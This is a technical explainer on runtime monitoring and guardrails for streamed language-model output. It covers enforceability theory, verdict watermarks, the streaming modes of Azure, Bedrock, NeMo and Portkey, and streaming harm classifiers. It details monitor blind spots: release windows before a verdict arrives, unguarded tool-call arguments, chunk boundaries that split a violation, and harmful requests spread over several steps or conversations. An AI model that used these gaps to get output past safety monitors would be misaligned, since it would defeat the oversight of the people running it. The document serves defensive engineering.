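The rule "Every claim is followed by a source" would never get a final verdict on an endless run, but an answer's verdict becomes final when the answer ends. Until then the verdict is "?", even if every claim so far has a source, because the next sentence may make a claim without one. A deadline makes violations final sooner. If a source must appear within 50 tokens of its claim, a claim that ends at token 100 needs a source by token 150. If none has appeared by then, the verdict becomes permanently false at token 151. A verdict of true must still wait until the answer ends. The deadline also makes the rule stricter, because a source at token 160 would have satisfied the original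 version.

Whether text breaks the rule against harmful instructions depends on how its parts combine and on the surrounding context. "Pour both cleaners into the drain together" looks like dangerous advice, but if the sentence continues "and you will need an ambulance", it is a warning, and the monitor should withdraw its flag. A "safe" verdict can also prove wrong when harmless steps add up to something harmful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents. In STAC, a collection of multi-step attacks, more than 90% of attacks succeed because each tool call is benign and only the chain of calls breaks the rule.

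Strictly, the verdict on the harm rule is therefore "?" until the answer ends, which does little to protect someone who is already reading. In practice, monitors output a provisional "safe" or "unsafe" instead. The application needs a period of allowed lateness for these verdicts and a way to retract them, but it needs neither for a final verdict.

The company could also change the rule to "at no point may the text so far amount to harmful instructions". A violation verdict on a harmful prefix would then be final, even if a warning followed. This version suits a reader who might act on each sentence as it arrives, but it could forbid the sensible warning about drain cleaners. A "safe" verdict on the answer would still be provisional.

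### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can detect a violation may not be able to prevent it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program that is about to break them. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It has no information about the program's future, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a rule-breaking prefix through on the chance that later steps will repair it.

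One of Schneider's monitors forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The same rule would keep an AI agent from reading a private document and then emailing it to someone. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules of this kind on agents' tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies them while the model is still generating its output, and reports full compliance and no harm on several benchmarks.

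Halting a program can't make it do what it should. In another of Schneider's examples, the only action a seller may take after receiving a payment is to deliver the service. A seller who takes no action obeys the rule, but the customer gets nothing. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task safely.

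A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Every violation shows in a finite prefix, but halting the program can't prevent one because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before the limit. If the source rule had a limit of 50 tokens, a monitor could likewise stop the model at token 150. The answer would stay within the limit but end with an unsourced claim, which is not what the company wanted.

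Ligatti and colleagues defined monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can halt, drop and add. The researchers require that the output obeys the rule and that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of a run that was already valid.

The extra powers add nothing if the monitor must pass on each valid action before it considers the next one, at least when the program may perform any actions in any order. All four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties. Under the source rule, for example, the monitor must either release a claim when it arrives or change the output. Releasing the claim breaks the rule if the answer stops there, while dropping it damages a valid answer if a source would have followed.

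A monitor that can withhold output avoids this choice. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can enforce any property on finite runs. It suppresses actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then inserts everything it has suppressed. In their example, a customer takes apples and has to pay for them, so the monitor holds back the taking until the payment arrives and then releases both. For the chatbot's answer, it would hold each claim until its source appeared. For the harm rule, it would release text as long as the answer so far was acceptable, hold any text that made it unacceptable, and release that text only if later text made the answer acceptable again. If the answer was still unacceptable when it ended, the reader would have its longest acceptable prefix.

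The theorem puts no limit on the wait. If a source came only at the end of a long answer, the reader would see nothing after the first claim until then. The theorem also covers only rules about single runs. If someone asked for half of a dangerous procedure in each of two conversations, each answer could be acceptable on its own, and a monitor that judges each conversation separately would miss the combination.

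### What remains possible after release

In the apple example, the sale is final because the automaton can't change or retract an action after writing it to the output. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this limit to the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. If an action it can only observe breaks the rule, the monitor detects the violation but can't prevent it. A monitor can likewise only observe text that an application releases before the verdict arrives, so each of its powers is reduced.

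| Power | While the application holds the text | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The consumer never receives the violation | Later text stops, but the violation is already out |
| Suppress | The monitor can remove the passage | Nothing remains to suppress |
| Insert | The monitor can add text before or after the passage | The monitor can only append |

The monitor can still satisfy the version of the source rule that has no deadline by appending a source, but nothing it appends can undo the printing of a key.

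A monitor can also respond to an action that it could not prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the logins, even though it can't prevent the failure. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can neither make the delivery nor stop the clock. A company could apply an enforceable rule to its chatbot by refusing every request that uses the key after the key has appeared in the output. This would make the key useless to anyone who had seen it, although the verdict would come too late to recover it.

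### Missing and out-of-order events

So far the monitor has received every action up to the present, in order. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) drops that assumption. Its monitors receive timestamped messages from the parts of a distributed system, and the network may delay, reorder or lose them. Storing the messages and sorting them before checking the rule can delay the report of a violation that the stored messages already prove.

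Their monitor instead keeps a timeline with explicit gaps. The timeline starts as a single gap. A message about an event at time *t* splits a gap into the part before *t*, the point *t* and the part after it. Further messages can add details to a point, and when the monitor learns that nothing happened in a gap, it removes the gap. It can learn this from sequence numbers on the messages, since no event falls between two events whose messages have consecutive numbers.

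The monitor evaluates a rule as true, false or unknown. "False and unknown" gives false, because one broken condition is enough to break the rule, while "true and unknown" gives unknown. For example, one rule says that a customer who spends more than $2,000 in one transaction may not make another for three days. Suppose Alice spends $2,500 on Monday, and the message about her Wednesday purchase arrives before any news of Tuesday. The monitor can report the violation immediately, because nothing that happened on Tuesday could change the verdict. If the monitor knows only of purchases on Monday and Friday, and is missing news from the days between, the verdict is unknown.

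Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe a monitor that evaluates a property as true, false or unknown when some observations are missing. They prove that filling a gap in the observations never changes a verdict of true or false, and that the monitor outputs such a verdict as soon as the evaluation produces one. If messages arrive after finite delays and nothing fails, the monitor eventually reports both violations and compliance, but a lost message can leave a verdict unknown forever.

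The monitor detects some violations later than logically necessary. A self-contradictory rule such as "*p* always holds, and *p* always fails later" is false from the start, but the monitor reports this only when it receives an event where *p* fails. A monitor that caught all such cases immediately could decide whether any given rule in this logic is satisfiable, and no algorithm can do that.

These results mean that an application checking an answer in chunks should handle flags and clearances differently. In the earlier example, the application had verdicts on chunks 1 to 6, 8 and 9, and its verdict watermark was stuck at the end of chunk 6. If chunk 8 contains the complete key, the answer has broken the rule whatever chunk 7 contains, and the application should act on the flag at once. But it can't clear the text through chunk 8 without a verdict on chunk 7, because the key might be in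 chunk 7 or might start there and end in chunk 8. Likewise, when several monitors judge the same text, one violation settles the combined verdict even if other monitors haven't reported yet.

The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule. An answer generated at 80 tokens a second and split into ten-token chunks produces eight events a second, so a monitor that handles 1,000 events a second could follow about 125 answers at once.

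### Exact rules and learned classifiers

All these theorems assume an exact rule, one that gives a definite answer for every complete run. "The output contains these 20 characters in this order" is exact, but "the output reveals the key" is not, because a model could spell the key backwards or describe it one character at a time. "The answer amounts to harmful instructions" is even less exact, and companies usually train a classifier to estimate it from examples.

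A classifier's "unsafe" means that the text resembles harmful examples, and it carries no proof about every continuation. Nothing in its training guarantees that the verdict will persist when more text arrives. A developer can force persistence by treating the first flag as final, but this also makes every false alarm final. If a monitor wrongly flags a safe prefix in 0.5% of checks, and the errors are independent, then over 16 checks it will stop

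1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 7.7%

of safe answers. In practice, successive prefixes share most of their text, so the errors are probably correlated and the figure would be lower.

Some systems combine a formal monitor with a learned component. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which converts a conversation's messages into simple true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), monitors with two to four states read events from a learned abstraction of an agent's actions. The estimated risks depend on how well that abstraction describes future runs.

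Such systems can give a wrong verdict even when their logic is correct. The guarantee that filling gaps never overturns a verdict holds only if the monitored components send no bogus messages, and a misclassified sentence is in effect a bogus message. If a classifier accepts an invented web address as a source, the formal monitor will mark the claim as sourced and output "true" as its final verdict at the end of the answer.

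## Azure, Amazon Bedrock and NeMo Guardrails: what commercial filters promise about streamed text

A company that streams a model's answers rarely has to build its own monitor, because the services that host models usually offer one. The company then has to rely on the vendor's documentation for what it can assume about late verdicts. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, documents its filter's behavior most exactly, down to character positions in the text. Amazon's cloud division (AWS) and the chipmaker NVIDIA promise less. None of the three describes its product in stream-processing terms, so the comparisons with watermarks below are inferences.

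### Azure's asynchronous filter

Azure runs every prompt and answer through classifiers, as Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains. Some rate the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale from safe to high severity. Optional ones look for known song lyrics, articles or source code. By default, Azure buffers a streamed answer and sends the user each chunk only after the filters have passed it.

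With its asynchronous filter, Azure releases each token immediately and checks the text in the background. If it finds a violation, it sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating text.

Microsoft at first limited this mode to approved, trusted customers (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). By 2026, Microsoft's *Content streaming* listed it as generally available to all customers, though whoever switches it on needs permission to change the filter settings. Microsoft recommends it for internal developer tools and for writing assistants that can remove text they have already shown, and the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

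Another reason some developers choose the asynchronous filter is to fix a jerky display. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, passes on users' advice to select this filter when Azure's answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. With this setting, Azure releases text without waiting for the filter to check it.

Microsoft states the limit in characters, so its length in time depends on the language and the speed of the model. If English text averages four characters per token, then

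1,000 characters ÷ 4 characters per token = 250 tokens

At 80 tokens a second, the model writes 250 tokens in 3.1 seconds. At 54 tokens a second, the speed listed for GPT-6 Astra, this takes 4.6 seconds. Both figures assume a steady speed and no network delay. Chinese text has fewer characters per token. At 1.5 characters per token, the window would hold 667 tokens, or about eight seconds of output at 80 tokens a second.

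Many answers are shorter than the 1,000-character window. The average answer in *SentGuard*'s test had 160 tokens, or about 640 characters, so Azure could deliver all of it before the signal and still keep its promise. The window is most dangerous for a program that runs commands as they arrive. A command that deletes a directory can be shorter than 20 characters, so 50 such commands could fit within the window.

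Microsoft does not specify whether the 1,000-character window begins at the start or the end of the violating text. If the violating passage is 400 characters long, the signal could be due 1,000 or 1,400 characters after the passage begins. The promise also depends on a working filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and returns an error object in place of the filtering results.

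### An offset that behaves like a watermark

In asynchronous mode, Azure sends its verdicts in annotation messages, separate from the messages that carry the answer's tokens. Each annotation includes three character positions. `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the text that the annotation covers, and `check_offset` gives the amount of text that Azure has "fully moderated".

Microsoft adds that `check_offset` never decreases and that it is an exclusive lower bound on the `end_offset` of future annotations:

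`check_offset` now < `end_offset` of every later annotation

If a verdict's event time is the position where its stretch of text ends, `check_offset` as defined has the conformance property of a watermark. It is also monotonic, because it "never decreases". The definition lacks liveness, because it doesn't require `check_offset` to reach any particular position.

`check_offset` is a better guide to how much text has been checked than the absence of a violation signal. If a client, the program that receives the stream, has received 3,000 characters and no violation signal, then under the 1,000-character promise roughly the first 2,000 should contain no violation that the filters can detect. But this estimate would keep advancing with the text even if the filter had crashed and the annotations had stopped, whereas `check_offset` would stand still. A developer could treat a gap of, say, 2,000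 characters between `check_offset` and the newest text as a fault and pause whatever uses the output.

### Two sample streams, message by message

Microsoft publishes two sample streams from the asynchronous filter. In one, the user asks "What is color?" and the answer passes. In the other, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and Azure blocks the answer. The timestamps date from August and November 2023 and the model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Microsoft's 2026 page reprints both. Microsoft has shortened the samples, leaving these annotations of the answers:

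| Stream | Verdict | `check_offset` | Stretch covered | Finish reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Safe in four categories | 44 | 44 to 198 | None |
| Passing, after "stop" | Safe in four categories | 506 | 44 to 571 | None |
| Blocked | Safe in four categories | 65 | 65 to 1056 | None |
| Blocked | Protected text detected and filtered | 65 | 65 to 1056 | "content_filter" |

The blocked stream opens with a verdict on the prompt, which is rated safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The song then arrives in pieces ("Hey", " Jude", a comma, and so on). The first annotation covers characters 65 to 1056 and rates them safe in the same four categories. A client that checked only these ratings would now consider those 991 characters cleared. The next message covers the same characters and blocks them as protected text, and the stream ends.

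The two verdicts are compatible because a "safe" rating covers only its own category, and harmless lyrics can still be copyrighted. The client could have avoided the mistake by watching `check_offset`, which stays at 65 in both messages. Azure never reported any of the lyrics as fully moderated.

This resembles the rule for several monitors on one output, where the combined watermark advances only as far as the slowest monitor's. The sample doesn't prove that Azure works this way. In the passing stream, `check_offset` also stays at the start of the answer after the first "safe" annotation, although no block follows. Azure may have been waiting for another filter or for more context.

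The block is also more final than the ratings before it. Zarfati describes protected-material detection as snippet matching, which looks for token sequences that also appear in an index of known texts. This is close to an exact rule, because later text cannot remove a match. A "safe" rating for violence, by contrast, is a classifier's estimate from the text so far, and later text may change it.

In the stream that passes the filter, the first annotation covers characters 44 to 198. More text follows, then a message with the finish reason "stop", which means that the model has finished. The annotation on characters 44 to 571 arrives after that message, so a client that stopped reading at "stop" would miss it. If that annotation had reported a block, the client would presumably have received "stop" first and "content_filter" afterwards. The late annotation has an empty finish reason, so a program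 that keeps only the latest value would also lose the "stop".

The late annotation covers text starting at character 44, far below its own `check_offset` of 506. The previous `check_offset` was 44, so this may simply be the verdict that moved it to 506. But Microsoft's definition restricts only where later annotated stretches end, so Azure could still send an annotation on characters 44 to 700, and that annotation could be a block. Microsoft's phrase "fully moderated" suggests that the first 506 characters are settled, but its formal definition does not guarantee this. A careful client should therefore accept a later block that reaches back below `check_offset`, which in practice means setting a period of allowed lateness. If the client runs code from the cleared part of an answer, it risks Azure later blocking that part.

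In the passing stream, the last annotation rates characters 506 to 571 as safe, but `check_offset` never moves past them. A client that waited for `check_offset` to reach the end of every answer would wait forever. Batch systems solve this by moving the watermark to infinity once they have processed all the data. Azure's end-of-stream marker can presumably serve the same purpose, since no annotation can follow it, but Microsoft doesn't confirm this. If the connection breaks before the marker arrives, the client should treat everything above the last `check_offset` as unsettled.

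A client must also work out which characters the offsets refer to. Microsoft counts from the beginning of the prompt, but "What is color?" has 14 characters and the first annotation of its answer starts at 44. For the 33-character "Hey Jude" prompt, the annotation starts at 65. Azure probably counts the prompt in JSON, the data format of the request. The two lists of messages are exactly 44 and 65 characters long when written as compact JSON, including brackets, field names and the backslashes before quotation marks.

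Two matches are limited evidence, but they show that a client shouldn't count from the prompt as the user typed it, because it would be 30 characters off in one sample and 32 in the other. It could instead treat the `start_offset` of the first annotation as the position of the answer's first character, and test this on its own traffic. Even then, the client can't use the blocked stretch to find one offending sentence, because it covers the whole answer up to character 1056. Microsoft describes these stretches as low-granularity.

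### Text flagged late and copyright cover

A late verdict can also shift legal risk to the customer. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. *Content filtering* states that material flagged retroactively "may not be eligible" for this protection.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out the conditions for the commitment's coverage. Since May 21, 2024, the commitment has excluded any text that the asynchronous filter later flags as protected. It still covers flagged code, but only if the customer complies with the licence that Azure cites. The conditions contain no exception for text that an application deletes when the flag arrives.

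In the "Hey Jude" sample, the application had already received several verses. If it displayed them and the rights holder made a claim, Microsoft would not have to defend the customer. In the default mode, the filter would have checked the lyrics before the application received them. Oddly, the exclusion applies to a song that the filter detects too late but not to one it never detects.

### Amazon Bedrock's synchronous and asynchronous modes

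Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several companies. Its monitor, Guardrails, offers the same basic choice as Azure. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers and scans one or more chunks before the user receives them. The asynchronous mode sends each chunk at once and scans it in the background. If that scan finds a violation, Guardrails blocks the chunks that follow.

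AWS sets no limit on how late Bedrock's verdict can arrive. Azure's customers can plan around a limit of 1,000 characters, but Bedrock's would have to measure the delay themselves, which gives them only a rule of thumb. The values for Bedrock's streaming mode setting are also easy to get wrong, because one streaming interface expects "ASYNCHRONOUS" while AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists "sync" and "async" for another.

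Asynchronous mode also lacks masking. In synchronous mode, a guardrail can replace a name or an email address with a placeholder such as {EMAIL} and let the rest of the answer through. Like an edit automaton, it suppresses the original and inserts something else, which it can do only while it holds the text. A company that relies on masking therefore has to accept the delay or protect private data another way.

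AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* uses an example guardrail that blocks any mention of heavy metal music. When the guardrail blocks an answer, the client receives the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" and a message prewritten by the developer, such as an apology. During streaming, this message arrives in the same stream as the answer. In asynchronous mode, a user might therefore read the names of three bands and then the apology, and a program that saved the streamed text to a file would save both.

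Bedrock returns the same stop reason for masking and blocking, although only a masked answer is still usable. To tell them apart, the client must enable a trace, a detailed record of the guardrail's decisions. AWS warns customers not to log the trace alongside ordinary responses, because it contains the original, unmasked values.

The trace can also show that the guardrail left some text unexamined. In the heavy metal example, the trace lists 39 of 72 characters as guarded. Those 39 are the user's request, and the other 33 are an instruction that the developer left outside the guarded block. The count is useful evidence of a gap, but it can't replace a verdict watermark, which would also show where the unjudged text is.

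The most important gap for agents is that Bedrock's guardrail doesn't evaluate the arguments a model writes for a tool call, in either mode. If an agent sends an email through a tool, the text of the email may be one of those arguments, in which case the absence of a warning is no evidence that the email is safe. Microsoft has added checkpoints for tool calls and tool responses to its agent service, but they are still in preview and the developer has to switch them on.

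Some of Bedrock's checks deliver late verdicts because of what they measure. The relevance check tests whether an answer addresses the user's question, and Bedrock treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. Relevance is therefore a co-safety property, meaning that one relevant chunk is enough to confirm it but an irrelevant opening can't rule it out. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model starts with the capital of the United Kingdom, Tokyo could still appear in the next sentence. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* acknowledges that Bedrock might not label a streamed answer "irrelevant" until the user has all of it.

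Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks translate an answer into formal logic and test it against a company's rules, for example on who qualifies for a mortgage. They don't support streaming, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells developers to validate complete responses. The checks report their findings but never block a response, so if the verdict must arrive before the user acts, the application itself has to hold the whole answer until the checks finish.

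### NeMo Guardrails: chunk size and context

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for companies that want to run monitors themselves. It leaves more decisions to the developer, and its settings make the tradeoff between speed and context unusually clear. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists these defaults:

- `enabled` is false, so the developer must switch on streaming with output checks.
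- `chunk_size` is 200 tokens, the amount of text that a check processes.
- `context_size` is 50 tokens, the amount carried over from one chunk to the next.
- `stream_first` is true, so the client receives tokens before the check runs on them.

Under the last default, a NeMo developer who enables streaming and changes nothing else gets early release, which developers on Azure and Bedrock have to request. At 80 tokens a second, NeMo's first check begins after 2.5 seconds, when the client already has 200 tokens, or about 800 characters of English.

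When a check fails, the client receives an error object with the code "content_blocked". NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges that the user may already have received the objectionable text, and makes the caller responsible for handling this. It also says that checking chunk by chunk keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content. That can be true only with `stream_first` off, but the article's sample configuration turns it on.

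NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as checks for invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that spread across chunks. The context carried over from the previous chunk is meant to catch these. NVIDIA starts a check when the buffer reaches the chunk size. If the carried-over tokens count towards that size, each 200-token check after the first covers 150 new tokens and 50 old ones.

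A passage is then certain to fall whole within one check only if it is at most 51 tokens long, one more than the context. A longer passage may be split, depending on where it begins. For a passage of *L* tokens, with *L* between 51 and the chunk size, the share of starting positions that keep it whole is

(chunk size − *L* + 1) ÷ (chunk size − context size)

For 100 tokens and the default settings, this gives 101 ÷ 150, or 67%. The table compares other settings for a 1,000-token answer. "Tokens read" counts the carried-over tokens each time a check reads them.

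| Chunk / context | First check, at 80 tokens a second | 100-token passages kept whole | Checks | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 50 | 2.5 s | 67% | 7 | 1,300 |
| 128 / 50 | 1.6 s | 37% | 13 | 1,600 |
| 200 / 100 | 2.5 s | 100% | 9 | 1,800 |
| 128 / 100 | 1.6 s | 100% | 33 | 4,200 |

A developer can have both early checks and generous context only by using much more computing. If the 50 tokens were in addition to the 200, the default would keep 76% of 100-token passages whole, and only passages of up to 51 tokens would still be guaranteed to stay whole.

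These percentages describe what the monitor can see and don't translate directly into detection rates. A classifier may recognise a violation from half of it. But if an answer names one dangerous ingredient at token 10 and the other at token 400, no setting in the table puts them in the same check. *SentGuard* avoids this by judging the whole prefix each time. With checks at the same points as NeMo's defaults, that would mean reading 4,450 tokens instead of 1,300, and the difference grows with the length of the answer.

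Other products offer similar controls. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets a default interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, so a 1,000-character answer needs 20 checks. A longer interval produces larger chunks and fewer calls. Kong sells a gateway, a service that sits between an application and its models, and its add-on for AWS's guardrails has an adjustable buffer. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses 50 tokens as an example and notes that a smaller buffer allows quicker rejection. Intervals this short reduce accuracy if each check sees only its own chunk, because 12 tokens often don't complete a sentence.

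### Portkey: one verdict after the stream has ended

Portkey, another gateway, passes the model's tokens on as they arrive and checks the full answer after the stream has ended, so its monitor has all the context. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* explains that the client then receives the results in one additional message. As with OpenAI's moderation scores, no part of the answer has a verdict until the end, when the results cover the whole answer at once.

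Portkey's additional message comes after the marker that normally closes a stream, so a client that stops reading at the marker will miss it. Azure's late annotation arrives before the marker. When a check fails on an ordinary request, Portkey can refuse the answer, retry, or switch to another model, but during streaming it leaves these actions to the client.

By default, Portkey runs the checks but doesn't send the client the verdict, so as to stay compatible with OpenAI's format. To receive it, the developer must set a particular header to false. Portkey's sample function for evaluating the results makes this more dangerous, because when it finds no results it returns "true", the value for a pass, with a comment that the guardrails didn't run. A developer who copied the function but forgot the header would see every answer pass, however many checks had failed. Another Portkey sample handles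 this better by giving such answers the status "no_guardrails", which keeps unjudged output separate from approved output.

Portkey's sample code for retries is safer than the streaming arrangement suggests, because it collects the whole answer and returns it only after the checks have passed. The user therefore sees nothing until the end, as they would without streaming.

### What each mode leaves to the client

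| Service and mode | What it holds back | When the verdict comes | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | Each chunk | Before release | Check whether a block cut the answer short |
| Azure, asynchronous | Nothing | Within about 1,000 characters of a violation | Track `check_offset`, read past "stop", handle text already released |
| Bedrock, synchronous | One or more chunks | Before release for most checks | Use the trace to tell masking from blocking |
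| Bedrock, asynchronous | Nothing | At no guaranteed point | Protect private data by other means, handle text already released |
| NeMo, `stream_first` off | Each chunk | Before release | Handle the error object |
| NeMo, `stream_first` on (default) | Nothing | After the check on each chunk | Watch for the error object, handle text already released |
| Portkey, streaming | Nothing | After the whole answer | Set the header, read past the end marker, decide what to do |

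In the modes that hold text back until it has been checked, any chunk that reaches the client has passed, provided the monitor was working. The client therefore doesn't need offsets, but it still has to look at the finish reason to see whether the filter cut the answer short. If Azure blocks the fourth chunk of an answer, the user keeps the first three, which may be misleading on their own. For example, a set of instructions could stop just before the warning that made them safe.

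In the modes that release text immediately, only Azure reports how far moderation has progressed. A NeMo client that has received 600 tokens and no error can't tell whether the monitor has stopped or the text has passed three or four checks. Bedrock's asynchronous mode has the same weakness.

A Bedrock customer can get around this by calling the guardrail directly through ApplyGuardrail, an AWS interface that judges text without running a model. If the application sends it numbered chunks, each with some earlier text for context, the replies provide a conformant verdict watermark. This takes more programming and at least one request per chunk, but it lets the application hold a payment or a command until the watermark has passed it, while the reader still receives text without delay.

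## Classifiers trained to judge unfinished answers

A chunk setting in NeMo or Bedrock determines how much text a classifier receives, but not whether the classifier can judge text that stops mid-sentence. Most guardrail classifiers were trained on complete answers, which researchers call full detection. Since 2025, several groups have trained classifiers for partial detection, or judging an answer while the model is still writing it. The accuracy and timing figures below come from their papers, and the estimates of exposure, flip rates and smoothing delays are calculated from those figures.

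Recall is the share of harmful answers that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only if precision and recall are both high. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that the classifier flags.

### The training gap

A classifier trained only on complete answers receives unfinished ones during streaming and processes them as if they were complete. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the training-inference gap and argue that it makes monitors stop harmful answers late.

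Yu and colleagues measured how late alarms come by training the same model with and without prefixes (the opening parts of answers). On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the model trained only on complete answers raised its first alarm at sentence 8.87 on average. Adding prefixes to the training data lowered that average to 2.58 and raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. On StreamSafe, their own dataset, the first alarm moved only from sentence 2.15 to 1.68.

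False alarms are the bigger problem in Li and colleagues' own results. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on complete answers and then ran it on every prefix of each answer. It caught 98% of harmful answers but flagged 37% of safe ones, compared with 7% when it judged complete answers. It flagged that many even though the stopping rule required ten prefixes with a harm score of at least 0.9. Yu and colleagues found the same fault in published guardrails built for complete answers. The worst, LlamaGuard3, flagged 59% of StreamSafe's safe answers at some point. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning, which may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it.

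In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap. They trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on prefixes of increasing length. After 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-answer score. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful answers above safe ones. Llama Guard scored 0.05 from the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 on the complete answer.

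These findings are compatible, because a classifier tested at one fixed point can be wrong only once per answer. A monitor that checks every token can be wrong hundreds of times, and one mistake can stop the answer. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stops answers, so they can't say how many safe answers it would have blocked.

### Streaming Content Monitor: a label for every token

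Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) is a version of Qwen2.5 that reads the prompt and then the answer, one token at a time, and gives each token a harm score between 0 and 1. It learns from the word labels on 29,000 prompt-response pairs and from one label for each whole answer. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and an extra penalty keeps the two consistent:

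penalty = −log(1 − *a* + *a* × *m*)

Here *a* is the score for the whole answer and *m* is the highest score of any token in it. When *a* is 0.9, the penalty is 1.66 if *m* is 0.1 and 0.09 if *m* is 0.9. The model therefore learns to give at least one token a high score in every harmful answer. Without the penalty, the largest SCM caught 92% of harmful answers instead of 97%.

After training, the developers remove the second scorer, and SCM stops an answer once *k* tokens have reached the threshold. The best setting was *k* = 4, and the four tokens did not have to be consecutive. With this setting, the largest SCM caught 97.2% of harmful answers and flagged 2.3% of safe ones. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after seeing 18% of it. About half of the stops came within the first 10% of the answer and over 80% within the first 30%.

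Harmful answers in the dataset average 416 words, so 18% of an average one is about 75 words, which is enough for a list of ingredients. The test answers come from the same collection as the training answers, so the results are probably better than they would be on answers from elsewhere.

### StreamGuard: forecasting what comes next

Researchers disagree about how to label a harmless opening that leads somewhere harmful. *Predict, Don't React* gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the boundary where an answer becomes unsafe, and it may rate this prefix safe because no instructions have appeared yet. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, in their 2025 version, learn to predict the label of the finished answer from each prefix. If the finished answer was harmful, even its first word, such as "The", counts as a harmful prefix. (Li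 and colleagues list Anthropic's classifiers among the monitors that need complete answers, but *Predict, Don't React* specifically describes their training on partial ones.)

StreamGuard, the classifier that *Predict, Don't React* introduces, estimates the average harm of likely continuations:

*V*(prefix) = E[harm(prefix + continuation)]

To create the training targets, the researchers had four open models each write four continuations of every prefix. An existing classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored the 16 continuations, and the average score became the target. If it rated 12 fully harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75, with a sampling error of about 0.11. Once trained, StreamGuard produces its forecast without writing any continuations.

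The main timing test used 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The largest StreamGuard model, with eight billion parameters, flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size and on its stricter setting, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard flagged about 22 more answers on time.

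A verdict counted as "on time" may still come too late, since the reader of an unbuffered stream may already have the whole harmful sentence. In 91% of the test answers the marked sentence was also the first, so the test provides little evidence about harm that begins halfway through a long answer. It also doesn't show how many tokens of warning the forecasts gave, though advance warning is their main attraction.

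StreamGuard's forecasts estimate how harmful the text that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models would write is, as judged by Qwen3Guard-8B. If the monitored model is less likely to write harmful text than those models, StreamGuard will probably overestimate the danger. It may also have learned Qwen3Guard-8B's mistakes.

### SentGuard: one sentence at a time

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, which contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut safe answers at many different positions and unsafe ones mostly around the sentence where the harm first appeared. This gives the model many examples of the transition it has to detect. Its results vary considerably between test sets:

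| Test set | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged | Share of answer read before the alarm | Approximate tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 26.7% | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 21 |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 22 |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 16 |

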